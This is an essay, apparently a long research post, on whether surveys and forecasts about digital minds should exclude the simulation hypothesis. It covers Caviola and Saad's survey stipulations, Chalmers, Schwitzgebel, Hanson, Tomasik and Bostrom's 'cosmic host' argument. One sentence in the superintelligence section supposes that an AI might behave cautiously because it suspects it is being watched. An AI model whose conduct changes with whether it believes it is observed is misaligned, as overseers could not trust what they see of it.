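| Chance that anyone ever creates one | 73% | 71% |
| Chance of one by 2025 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Chance of one by 2030 | 20% | 25.5% |
| Chance of one by 2050 | 50% | 49% |
| Years from the first one until their welfare capacity equals that of a billion humans | 5 | 89 |

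For the question in the last row, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The mean is far above the median because a few participants expected growth to take centuries. The mean excludes answers of "never", which Caviola and Saad entered as 10,000 years when they calculated the median.

### The instruction about simulators

The questionnaire *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) begins by defining digital minds to include brain simulations as well as AI systems. Participants must disregard any whose welfare capacity is well below a typical human's. They must also consider only digital minds that have been or will be created by our Earth-originating civilisation, "not by aliens or external simulators".

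The second and third are scope stipulations, instructions to leave certain cases out of a forecast. These can make a large difference. One participant expected conscious systems with less welfare capacity than a human to become so numerous within a year or two that their combined capacity would be comparable to humanity's, but none of these systems counted towards the forecast.

In their report on the results, Caviola and Saad say they made the third stipulation because speculative hypotheses about minds from elsewhere could substantially change the estimates, and because they wanted participants to focus on populations that are easier to forecast and more obviously relevant to human decisions.

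People ignore simulation hypotheses by default in many contexts, but Caviola and Saad explain in a footnote that they thought it risky to rely on this in a survey about digital minds, because the topic brings arguments for the simulation hypothesis to mind. They cite Bostrom, Chalmers, Greene, Thomas and an earlier report by Saad. They add that some questions concern very large populations. Without an explicit exclusion, asking when digital minds will have the welfare capacity of a trillion humans would have encouraged people to think about minds created elsewhere.

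The list of participants supports the first of these worries. Chalmers is among those who agreed to let the report name them, and he has put his credence that we are simulated at 25% or more. Without the stipulation, he could not consistently have given less than that for a digital mind existing by 2025, whatever he thought of the AI systems of the time. (The report does not publish anyone's answers by name.)

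A few such participants would have had little effect on the medians, but the means are more sensitive. If ten otherwise typical participants had each added a 25% credence in being simulated, the mean for 2025 would have risen from 8.3% to about 11.7%. A reader could easily have mistaken the increase for greater confidence that current AI systems are conscious.

Counting minds made by simulators would have caused more trouble for the questions about growth, which ask how many years will pass between the first digital mind and some later total. Participants who counted those minds would have had to guess when the simulators made the first one, and readers could not have used an answer of a few years to judge how fast companies on Earth might increase the number of conscious AI systems.

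### Which minds count as ours

The third stipulation excludes any simulators above us, but not the simulated people our own civilisation might create. If historians on Earth one day run ancestor simulations, the people in them count if they are conscious and have roughly human welfare capacity. Digital minds that our descendants make in space, or that AI systems built on Earth make without human help, presumably count too. Several participants mentioned that digital minds or other AI systems might become producers.

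"Earth-originating" excludes aliens clearly enough, but it excludes simulators less clearly. The report describes simulators of our universe as entities that do not originate from Earth. In an ancestor simulation, however, the simulators come from the original Earth that ours copies, and a participant might regard them as our own civilisation at a later date. The words "external simulators" in the questionnaire settle this case, since whoever runs our world is outside it.

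They do not quite settle another case. Suppose we are purely simulated and a couple has a child. The child will grow into a person with ordinary human welfare capacity, and is also part of a computer system that feels things. The parents belong to our civilisation, so a literal-minded participant might say that our civilisation has been creating digital minds for as long as people have had children. Caviola and Saad plainly meant to exclude this, because the simulators are responsible for the existence of any simulated people on Earth. An instruction not to count human beings, even if they turn out to be simulated, would have removed the doubt.

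The survey does not show how carefully participants read the stipulation. They had to complete a comprehension check by selecting, from four systems, those that met the survey's conditions. The correct choices were:

- an AI system created in the US with subjective experience and at least roughly human welfare capacity
- an emulation of a human brain, created in China, that can experience whatever a biological human can

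The incorrect choices were an AI system that can do virtually all economically useful tasks, and one that navigates by detecting colours and shapes but lacks subjective experience. Both were incorrect because neither was described as having subjective experience, not because they came from aliens or simulators, so a participant who had skipped the third stipulation could still have answered correctly. A fifth item describing a conscious person created by the simulators of our universe would have tested whether participants had noticed the stipulation.

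The answers for 2025 are some indirect evidence that respondents followed the instruction to exclude the hypothesis. The median was 4.5%, so at least half of them cannot have added a large credence in being simulated. But respondents who missed the instruction and thought the hypothesis very improbable would have given the same answers.

### Leaving minds out or assuming we are unsimulated

Caviola and Saad told participants which minds to count, but they did not ask anyone to assume that we are unsimulated. Forecasters call the second kind of instruction conditioning: you suppose that something is true and answer as you would if you were sure of it. Both kinds can be written for the same event:

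- Scope question: How likely is it that our own civilisation will have created a digital mind by 2050? Do not count minds created by aliens or by simulators of our universe.
- Conditional question: Assume that we are not living in a simulation. How likely is it that our own civilisation will have created a digital mind by 2050?

A forecaster who answers the scope question keeps her credence in being simulated. She ignores simulators' minds when she decides whether a digital mind has been created, but she should still consider whether simulators might prevent us from creating one, for example by shutting our world down first.

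The barrier that survey participants mentioned most often in their written comments on timing, by a wide margin, was a catastrophe that prevents anyone from creating digital minds. Caviola and Saad note that this should reduce the estimates for later years more than those for earlier ones, because the risk accumulates. Their list of such catastrophes includes human extinction and loss of control but not the end of a simulation, although the third stipulation does not prevent participants from adding it.

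The hypothesis can also raise a forecaster's estimate. If a person is purely simulated, then digital minds are possible, because she is one. A forecaster with 20% credence that she is purely simulated therefore can't consistently put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle below 20%, even if she counts none of the simulators' creations. This makes little difference at the survey's median of 90%, but it matters to someone who seriously doubts that software can be conscious.

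An example with invented figures shows both effects. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if she is not simulated, there is an 80% chance that digital minds are possible and, if they are, a 60% chance that we will create one by 2050. Her answer to the conditional question is then 80% × 60% = 48%.

If she is simulated, digital minds are certainly possible, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulators will end our world before we create one. That gives 60% × 90% = 54%. With 20% credence in being simulated, her answer to the scope question is

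(80% × 48%) + (20% × 54%) ≈ 49%

So the chance that she is simulated slightly raises her forecast, despite the risk of shutdown. It would lower the forecast only if she put that risk above 20%. The increase also assumes that if simulated humans can be conscious, so can the machines we are likely to build. Someone who rejects this should raise the forecast less or not at all. The table repeats the calculation with other numbers.

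| Credence in being simulated | Chance of shutdown in time, if simulated | Scope question | Conditional question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 49% | 48% |
| 20% | 50% | 44% | 48% |
| 99% | 10% | 54% | 48% |
| 99% | 50% | 30% | 48% |

The choice between the questions hardly matters for most people, but it makes a great difference for someone who accepts Thomas's argument and is nearly certain that she is simulated. The conditional question is about a situation that she thinks is almost certainly not hers, so her answer may be a poor guide to what she expects to happen.

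A forecaster told to suppose that she is unsimulated may also expect our civilisation to create fewer simulated people. According to Carlsmith's reply to Thomas, someone who supposes this should think it extremely unlikely that her descendants will simulate vast numbers of people like her. If the forecaster is told only to leave the simulators' minds out of her forecast, she can still allow for the possibility that we are simulated and will run such simulations ourselves.

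The survey does use conditioning elsewhere. In the questions about growth, welfare and politics, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, even if they thought this unlikely. The assumption affected their other expectations, as it should in a conditional forecast. At least one participant pointed out that if a digital mind arrives that early, digital minds are presumably easy to create or emerge as a side effect of progress in AI, so many more should follow quickly. The median of five years to reach the welfare capacity of a billion humans therefore does not describe what participants expected overall, since their median chance of any digital mind by 2040 was only 40%.

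The assumption that the first digital mind will be a machine-learning system from this century would have conflicted with the simulation hypothesis if Caviola and Saad had not already excluded simulators' minds. A purely simulated participant would be a digital mind herself, so she could not correctly assume that such a system would be the first of all. Because of the exclusion, she only has to assume that it will be the first one we make.

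Some participants may still have assumed that we are unsimulated. The questionnaire allowed them to make any assumption they needed, as long as they noted it in their comments. It also suggested that anyone weighing several possible futures focus on a middle one, which for someone with less than 50% credence in being simulated would probably be a future without simulators. The published numbers may therefore combine answers to the scope question with answers to something closer to the conditional question.

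### Exclusion by silence

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience existed at various dates:

| Date | AI researchers (median) | Public (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

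These questions place no limit on who made the AI system or where it is. Taken literally, they would count a conscious AI system that belonged to aliens or simulators. It is less clear whether they would count a simulated human. The survey describes AI systems as computer systems that do things which usually require a human, and few people would apply that description to their neighbours, even if they suspected their neighbours were simulated. The choice of "AI system" over "computer system" therefore partly excludes simulated humans, although the questions don't exclude them explicitly.

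Most respondents evidently did not count simulated people. At least half of the researchers who answered the question about 2024 gave a probability of 1% or less. Anyone who shared Chalmers's credence in the simulation hypothesis and counted simulated people would have had to give a higher one. The medians do not show whether these researchers rejected the hypothesis, did not think of it, or considered it outside the question.

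Not mentioning the simulation hypothesis was safer in this survey than it would have been in Caviola and Saad's. Dreksler and colleagues emailed researchers who had published at leading AI venues and told them only that the survey was about AI, so people with a special interest in digital minds had no particular reason to accept. The survey didn't ask about populations the size of a trillion humans, and its later questions about what companies and governments should do also make it clear that it concerns AI systems that people on Earth might build.

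The other respondents gave the year by which they thought such a system was 10%, 50% or 90% likely to exist. The answer box did not accept years before 1950. Dreksler and colleagues don't link this limit to simulators, but it would have stopped someone from reporting that conscious AI systems probably existed before humans had computers.

Saad and Caviola did not mention simulators in *Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2024), published a year before their survey. They define a takeoff as a change from a time when no digital minds have the capacity for welfare to a time when digital minds together have a great deal of it. They compare early takeoffs with late ones and fast with slow, and suggest counting a takeoff as low if total welfare capacity reaches that of roughly 10 billion humans within 50 years.

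If everyone on Earth is purely simulated, no such takeoff can begin here, because human history would contain no time without digital minds, and their welfare capacity would already be close to the level that Saad and Caviola would call low. The definition makes sense only if we are not purely simulated, or if it covers only the minds we create. They probably meant it to cover only the minds we create, since they treat digital minds as AI systems throughout. Saad had already considered simulators, and discussed the risk of shutdown in his 2023 report on simulations. Saad and Caviola made the stipulation explicit when they had to ask other people for numbers, since the 67 participants might not have shared their understanding of which minds the question covered.

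Caviola and Saad planned to repeat their survey every year but do not seem to have published a second round by early December 2026. Newer work mostly avoids the problem by asking about particular kinds of system. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports nationally representative US surveys in which about 17% of Americans think that some current AIs are sentient, compared with 18% in 2021. A respondent who believes she lives in a simulation can still answer no, because the existence of simulated people does not show that any chatbot feels anything.

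Questions about named groups exclude the hypothesis in a similar way. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about consciousness in infants, in which respondents selected the groups that they thought had some conscious members. Only 6% selected current AI systems, while 39% selected future ones. If we are simulated, every human is a digital mind, but a respondent who believed this would select the human groups and have no reason to change her answer about current AI systems. Her answer about future AI systems might change, because evidence that software can be conscious makes it more plausible that some of them will be.

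The same indirect effect could occur in a formal model. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) presents a method for estimating how strongly the evidence supports consciousness in a particular system. The method combines experts' judgements about the system's capacities with different perspectives on consciousness, weighted by how plausible experts find them. The results count against consciousness in large language models, though not decisively, and strongly favour it in chickens. The model evaluates one system at a time, so it produces no total that could include simulators' minds.

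An expert's credence in being simulated could still influence the weights. Anyone who thinks she is purely simulated has to reject the view that only living tissue can be conscious, so an expert with 25% credence in being simulated can give that view at most 75%. To remove this influence, the researchers would have to ask their experts to assume that we are not simulated. Leaving simulators' minds out of the count would not remove it.

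## When setting the hypothesis aside is justified

Setting the simulation hypothesis aside can mean disbelieving it, leaving it out of a question, or ignoring it in a decision. Godfrey-Smith disbelieves it, saying he doesn't take the possibility seriously, and he has to defend this with claims about brains and simulators. Caviola and Saad left simulators' minds out of their questions, which only required them to decide which minds they wanted to ask about. A woman choosing a pension is right to ignore the hypothesis if the same pension would be best whether or not she is simulated, even if she thinks she probably is.

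How likely someone thinks the hypothesis is doesn't settle whether they should set it aside. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) puts his credence at about 0.1% to 1% and still thinks that is high enough to worry about the consequences. Chalmers puts his at 25% or more, but he could still answer Caviola and Saad's questions as they asked them.

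### Ordinary beliefs in a simulated world

We have less need to mention the hypothesis if most of our beliefs would be true in a simulation. Chalmers claims in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that the objects around us would be real in a simulation, that we can't know we are not in one, and that life in one could be good. He calls the first claim simulation realism and uses it to stop the second from leading to general scepticism. The old argument about a deceiving demon assumed that if the demon were deceiving me, I would not know that it is sunny today. If it can really be sunny in a simulated world, I can know that it is sunny without knowing whether I am simulated.

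Chalmers bases simulation realism partly on the view that physical entities such as photons are whatever plays the roles our theories give them. If processes in a computer play the role of photons, then photons exist and consist of those processes. The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that experience acquaints us directly with space, and that a brain in a vat would attribute spatial properties to things that lack them. Chalmers compares space with colour. An apple looks as if a simple redness covered its surface. Physics finds no such redness, but we still call the apple red because it has the physical property that plays the role of redness. Physics has also shown that space is not quite what it seems, but it is still true that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall.

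A forecaster doesn't need to settle this dispute to predict that a company will double its stock of chips next year. Horgan and Chalmers would disagree about whether a simulated company's chips really take up space, but both would expect her to see the same deliveries, invoices and news reports. Beliefs about digital minds are an exception. If she is purely simulated, she could be wrong to believe that no computer has ever felt anything, because a computer would be producing her own feelings.

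### Small and deceptive simulations

Simulation realism only helps if the simulated world contains what we think it contains. Schwitzgebel thinks that, if we are simulated, we should not be confident that our world has a long past, a long future and billions of people. Simulators might have built a single city with a false screen at its edge, so that residents who left would stop existing and then return with false memories of a trip. Or they might have started our world on 1 April 2024, with the fossils, documents and memories already in place.

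If a simulated world began in 2024, a forecaster inside it might fit a curve to 15 years of AI progress, most of which never happened. If that world also ends this evening, it will never reach 2035, so her forecast for that year will be neither right nor wrong.

In reply, Chalmers asks again where the false memories would come from. Suppose that he is in New York and remembers a long Zoom conversation yesterday with Schwitzgebel in California, but the simulation contains only New York. Chalmers thinks that producing Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation would take something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel. The same is true of everyone else New Yorkers remember talking to. Those people have friends and colleagues who also turn up on video, so the simulation soon includes billions of people. Chalmers accepts that someone who has just woken up might be in a tiny simulation that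 will end before she tries to remember much. But he sees no natural stopping point between that and a simulation of the whole Earth.

Chalmers's reply is weaker if language models can stand in for people. He considers this, and mentions that Schwitzgebel built a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett whose short answers some people couldn't tell from Dennett's own. He says such a system would be a high-grade simulation of a person. But a language model can talk about a childhood in San Francisco without anyone simulating San Francisco, so the chain of friends and colleagues who need simulating could stop there. Vazza's critics made the same point about his detailed model of the Earth, arguing that simulators only have to keep things consistent where people check.

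Schwitzgebel adds that simulators could repair inconsistencies afterwards and rewrite people's memories. Chalmers treats such tampering as a separate sceptical problem, because it could also happen without a simulation. But he grants that code may be easier to manipulate than brains, so being simulated would still make tampering more likely.

Chalmers's better argument is the one already made against Turchin and colleagues, that we should count conscious people rather than simulations. Schwitzgebel answers that large simulations may be very rare because they take so many resources. Our own simulations of the whole planet, such as climate models, represent people only in aggregate. Chalmers says he has already allowed for the difference in resources by supposing that tiny simulations are a million times as common as large ones. On that assumption, the large ones would still contain about a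 thousand times as many people.

Chalmers thinks that if we are simulated, there is at least a 10% chance that our simulation is small. With his 25% credence in being simulated, that makes at least 2.5% overall. Schwitzgebel mentions 10%, 50% and 90% as possible values for the chance that a simulation we lived in would be small, but his credence in being simulated is only 1%, so even the highest value gives 0.9% overall. Chalmers is more optimistic than Schwitzgebel about life in a simulation, but by these figures he should be more worried about living in a small one.

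Our own experience might be some evidence about whether we are alone in a simulation. In an email exchange that Schwitzgebel (2011) published as *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom suggested that it might be impossible to imitate people realistically without making the imitations conscious. If so, the people we meet are evidence that we are not alone. Schwitzgebel replied that he had been by himself in his office for half an hour. He added that unconscious AI could probably have produced everything he had seen on the internet in that time, which is easier to believe now than it was in 2011.

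In the same reply, Chalmers discusses a different worry, raised by the philosopher Susan Schneider. She suggests that a superintelligent AI might have built our world partly to deceive us, with fake laws of nature, deepfakes and misinformation. Chalmers answers that simulators who intend to deceive us may fail. If they think they have fooled us into believing in tables, they have made a philosophical mistake, because there are tables in our world. Similarly, the "fake" laws are the real laws of the simulated world, even if the world outside has others. He accepts that simulators could mislead us about many particular matters, just as people already do. That possibility is more serious for a forecaster, because a few false reports about AI could spoil her forecast even if she is right that tables exist.

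A forecaster can still reasonably leave small or deceptive simulations out of a forecast. If our world ends tonight, planning for 2035 will have been useless whatever she predicted, so she loses little by assuming it won't end. But she should present this as an assumption, because the arguments don't show that a simulated world would probably be large and not deceptive.

### Whether to live differently

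Someone who can't rule out the hypothesis might still ignore it because it wouldn't change what she does. Bostrom says in his FAQ that, to a first approximation, we should do the same things whether or not we are simulated. He recommends brushing our teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *On whether we're living in a simulation* that if he could never hope to detect the simulation, he might put it at number 4,385 on his list of worries.

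Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, argues for bigger changes. He says we should base decisions on a weighted average over the worlds we might live in, so even a small credence in being simulated should have some influence on our decisions if our actions would have different consequences in a simulation. To estimate those consequences, he looks at what people simulate today and why. He expects that perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations will be for entertainment.

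His main example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one guest from the future. The simulation covers only the building and lasts one night. If the guest leaves to explore the city, the simulators might erase everyone at the party and simulate people on the streets instead. A simulated partygoer who knew this would try to keep the guest entertained and inside the building. She would have less reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation will end before she retires and does not include Ethiopia.

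Nobody knows that they are at such a party, but Hanson thinks that many possible simulations would give us reason to change how we live in the same ways. He concludes that, other things equal, we should care less about others, live more for today, try to take part in pivotal events, be entertaining and keep the famous people around us happy.

The partygoer can't detect the simulation any more than Aaronson can, so the fact that a simulation is undetectable doesn't by itself make the hypothesis irrelevant. Bostrom has a better reason for ignoring most of Hanson's advice. He says Hanson's considerations may be sound as far as they go, but they are weak and other considerations partly outweigh them.

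How weak they are depends on one's credence in being simulated. Suppose a simulated world has a 50% chance of ending before a woman retires. If her credence is 1%, the expected value of her savings falls by 0.5%, which she can ignore. At 20% it falls by 10%, and at 99%, the sort of credence Thomas's argument supports, it falls by about half.

The advice also depends on what the simulators want. If they are historians who discard any run that stops resembling real history, as Greene fears, a population that gave up saving and chased celebrities might be in more danger than one that carried on as usual. Hanson himself describes a similar conflict. Simulators might end a world in which too many people are confident they are simulated, but if many people in the simulators' own past said they were probably simulated, too few people saying so might also be a problem.

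### The exception for superintelligence

Bostrom makes an exception for superintelligent AI. He says in the FAQ that the possibility of simulators may be relevant to how we should create it and may affect what it chooses to do. His draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) sets out the reasoning. A cosmic host is one or more beings whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. They might be simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs or gods, and Bostrom thinks a host of some kind probably exists.

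Bostrom argues that if the host has norms, we have a prudential reason to respect them, because the host may be able to affect our interests. We may also have a moral reason, just as a visitor has to follow the rules of someone else's house. He concludes that we should build any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates with the host and doesn't insist that its own goals prevail.

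Bostrom's argument could affect policy on pausing AI development. He thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence could work out the norms better than we can and do more to follow them. If so, the host would disfavour delays that make it much more likely that we never build one. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In the first, a developer with a year's lead voluntarily stops to check its safety mechanisms. This pause tends to limit itself because competitors will eventually catch up. In the second, governments stop everyone in the world from running advanced AI models, and the forces behind the ban may grow stronger while it lasts. Bostrom thinks the ban would do more to increase the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence.

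A reply, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, objects that the idea rests on assumptions about what advanced civilisations and superintelligent AIs want, and that these need better grounding. The objection is fair, and it matters most where Bostrom's argument would change a decision. Many people already want AI to be cooperative and law-abiding for ordinary reasons, but a government that rejected a moratorium for the host's sake would be relying on a guess about the host.

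This argument would still apply without the simulation hypothesis, because Bostrom also expects a host if the universe is infinite. A superintelligence might also behave cautiously because it suspects that simulators are watching, even if there are none. Forecasters who are sure that we are not in a simulation should still allow for this possibility.

### What is at stake at the ground level

A person can think she is probably simulated and still act as if she were not, on the ground that her choices matter far more if she is unsimulated. Suppose that an unsimulated civilisation's future contains 10³⁰ times as much experience as Earth will contain in the next century, and that simulated worlds end within the century. She has only a one in a million credence in being at the ground level. She also thinks that the far future is a thousand times harder to influence than the present. Working on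 the far future still has the larger expected effect, by a factor of

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10³⁰ = 10²¹

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik quotes a comparison attributed to Michael Vassar. If you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because your actions matter a lot if you are right.

This is advice about action, and Napoleon could follow it while believing that he is probably mad. In the 2011 exchange, Schwitzgebel had used Napoleon to make a point about belief. He argued that the real Napoleon may have better grounds for thinking he is Napoleon than the patients do, however many of them there are, and that the same may be true of an unsimulated person who thinks she is unsimulated. Bostrom replied by imagining someone who moves in and out of a simulation on alternate days without noticing. If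 she always bet heavily that she was outside, she would soon lose her children's college funds.

Tomasik's objection to Vassar's advice is that the size of the future and the credence in being at the ground level are connected. A larger future has more computing in it, and so probably more simulations of people like us. Let M be the number of times larger the future is than the present, and let F, as in Tomasik's formula, be the fraction of its experience that occurs in simulated worlds like ours. For each unsimulated world at our stage there are then about F × M simulated ones. The credence in being at the ground level is about 1/(F × M), and multiplying by what is at stake there gives

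1/(F × M) × M = 1/F

Because the size of the future cancels out, Tomasik's ratio depends heavily on F and, once F is at least one in a million, hardly at all on how large the future is.

Someone who prioritizes the far future can reply that there may be no such simulations. If she is 99% confident that nobody will ever run them, she is probably at the ground level, and the whole far future is at stake. Tomasik answers that this reply works only if she counts the effects of her own action and ignores what her copies do. The table compares the two ways of counting, using his guesses and a future 10³⁰ times the size of the present.

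| What she assumes | How many times more the far future matters |
|---|---|
| Nobody simulates worlds like ours | 10³¹ |
| 1% chance that F is one in a million, counting only her own action | about 10³¹ |
| The same 1% chance, counting all her copies' actions | about 10⁹ |
| F is certainly one in a million | 10⁷ |

In the third row, there is a 1% chance that 10²⁴ copies of her help in the near term. The expected number of copies helping is therefore 10²², and 10³¹ divided by 10²² is 10⁹. Someone who accepts Thomas's argument gets the same figure without counting what the copies do. Her expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 10²², so her credence in being at the ground level is about one in 10²². Multiplying that by 10³¹ gives 10⁹.

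Tomasik needs three assumptions besides the one that most simulated worlds like ours are short. The first is that those worlds contain others to help. A simulation of one person in an otherwise empty world would have no one else to help, but he thinks, like Chalmers, that a person's acquaintances would be hard to fake. The second is that identical good deeds in different simulations count separately. The third is that helping in a simulation does some good overall. He worries that it might not, because if we reduced the number of suffering wild animals, the simulators might use the computing power this saved to run more Earths.

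Vassar's advice is therefore strongest for someone who counts only her own action and has a reasonable credence in being at the ground level. Even for her, it supports ignoring the hypothesis only when she is deciding what to do. A forecaster who assumed that we are unsimulated because more is at stake if we are would be describing the case she wants to plan for, which may not be the one she expects.

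### Not knowing what simulators want

Nobody has observed a simulator, and guesses about them vary enormously. Tomasik says the share of advanced civilisations' computing used to simulate worlds at our stage of history might be close to 100% or below one part in 10¹⁵. Bostrom says it is unclear how we could estimate the probability that our simulators resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about their motives. In 2011 he thought we should be modest about our ability to work out those motives, but not necessarily give up.

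A forecaster who has no idea what simulators want can't be confident that they would make no difference to her forecasts. That ignorance is a reason to give a wider range, rather than the number she would have given if she had never heard of simulators. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about the size of simulations. He regards radical ignorance as a reasonable position, but says that it conflicts with any confidence that a simulated world would be large.

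Ignorance can justify leaving the simulation hypothesis out of a decision if we have no more reason to think it favors one option than another. In an example from Bostrom's draft, delaying superintelligence may save the simulators computing power if they plan to run our world until a fixed date, but may use more if they plan to run it until superintelligence arrives. Someone with no idea which plan the simulators have can't use this consideration to decide when to build superintelligence.

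The simulation hypothesis can change a forecast without changing a decision. Suppose a laboratory could build superintelligence in 2030 or 2035, and thinks that simulators, if there are any, are 10% likely to end our world by 2040 whichever date it chooses. This risk gives it no reason to prefer either date. But if it thinks there is a 20% chance that we are simulated, it should lower its probability that our world will still exist in 2040 by two percentage points.

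A survey can also reasonably leave out simulators, because experts' guesses about them would be so unreliable. Caviola and Saad could ask about minds that are easier to forecast without claiming to know anything about the rest. Readers would be wrong to treat the answers as covering simulators too.

### A test for a forecast

Before leaving the hypothesis out, a forecaster can ask three questions:

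1. Would including it move the answer?
2. Would a decision that depends on the answer move too?
3. Can she report the part she leaves out separately?

A researcher need not mention the simulation hypothesis if including it would barely change her answer. If it would change her answer but no decision, she can leave it out and say so. If it would change a decision, she should leave it out of the main figure only if she reports its effect alongside.

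Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to hire staff to look after its models' welfare, and asks a forecaster how likely it is that a digital mind will exist by the end of 2036. She gives 30% if we are not simulated, and has a 20% credence that we are purely simulated. Her literal answer to the company's question is 20% + (80% × 30%) = 44%. The extra 14 points come from the possibility that humans are themselves digital minds. That possibility gives the company no reason to hire anyone, since it presumably treats humans as conscious already.

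She can restrict the question to digital minds that our civilisation creates. Even if she thinks a simulated world has a 10% chance of ending before it creates any, her estimate falls only from 30% to 29.4%. She should report about 30%, and can add a sentence saying that this excludes any minds simulators have made.

Suppose a foundation can pay either for work to improve the lives of digital minds in the distant future or for better treatment of farm animals this decade. With Tomasik's guesses, the far-future work would do 10³¹ times as much good, but a 1% chance that simulations are common reduces this to about a billion times as much. The foundation would still choose the far-future work.

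Other guesses would not justify setting the hypothesis aside. Suppose that experiences in the far future will be no more intense or controllable than ours, that they are a thousand times harder to influence, and that 1% of them will occur in simulated worlds like ours. Work on the far future then does a tenth as much good as helping the animals. If the foundation sees a 10% chance that simulations will be that common, and otherwise expects none, the two projects do equal expected good. At 20%, helping the animals does twice as much. These comparisons assume that the foundation counts what its copies do.

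The forecaster can keep simulations out of her main figure, but she should print a second figure next to it that includes them, along with the credence and the fraction of simulated experience she assumed. Otherwise the foundation would not see the one consideration that could reverse its choice.
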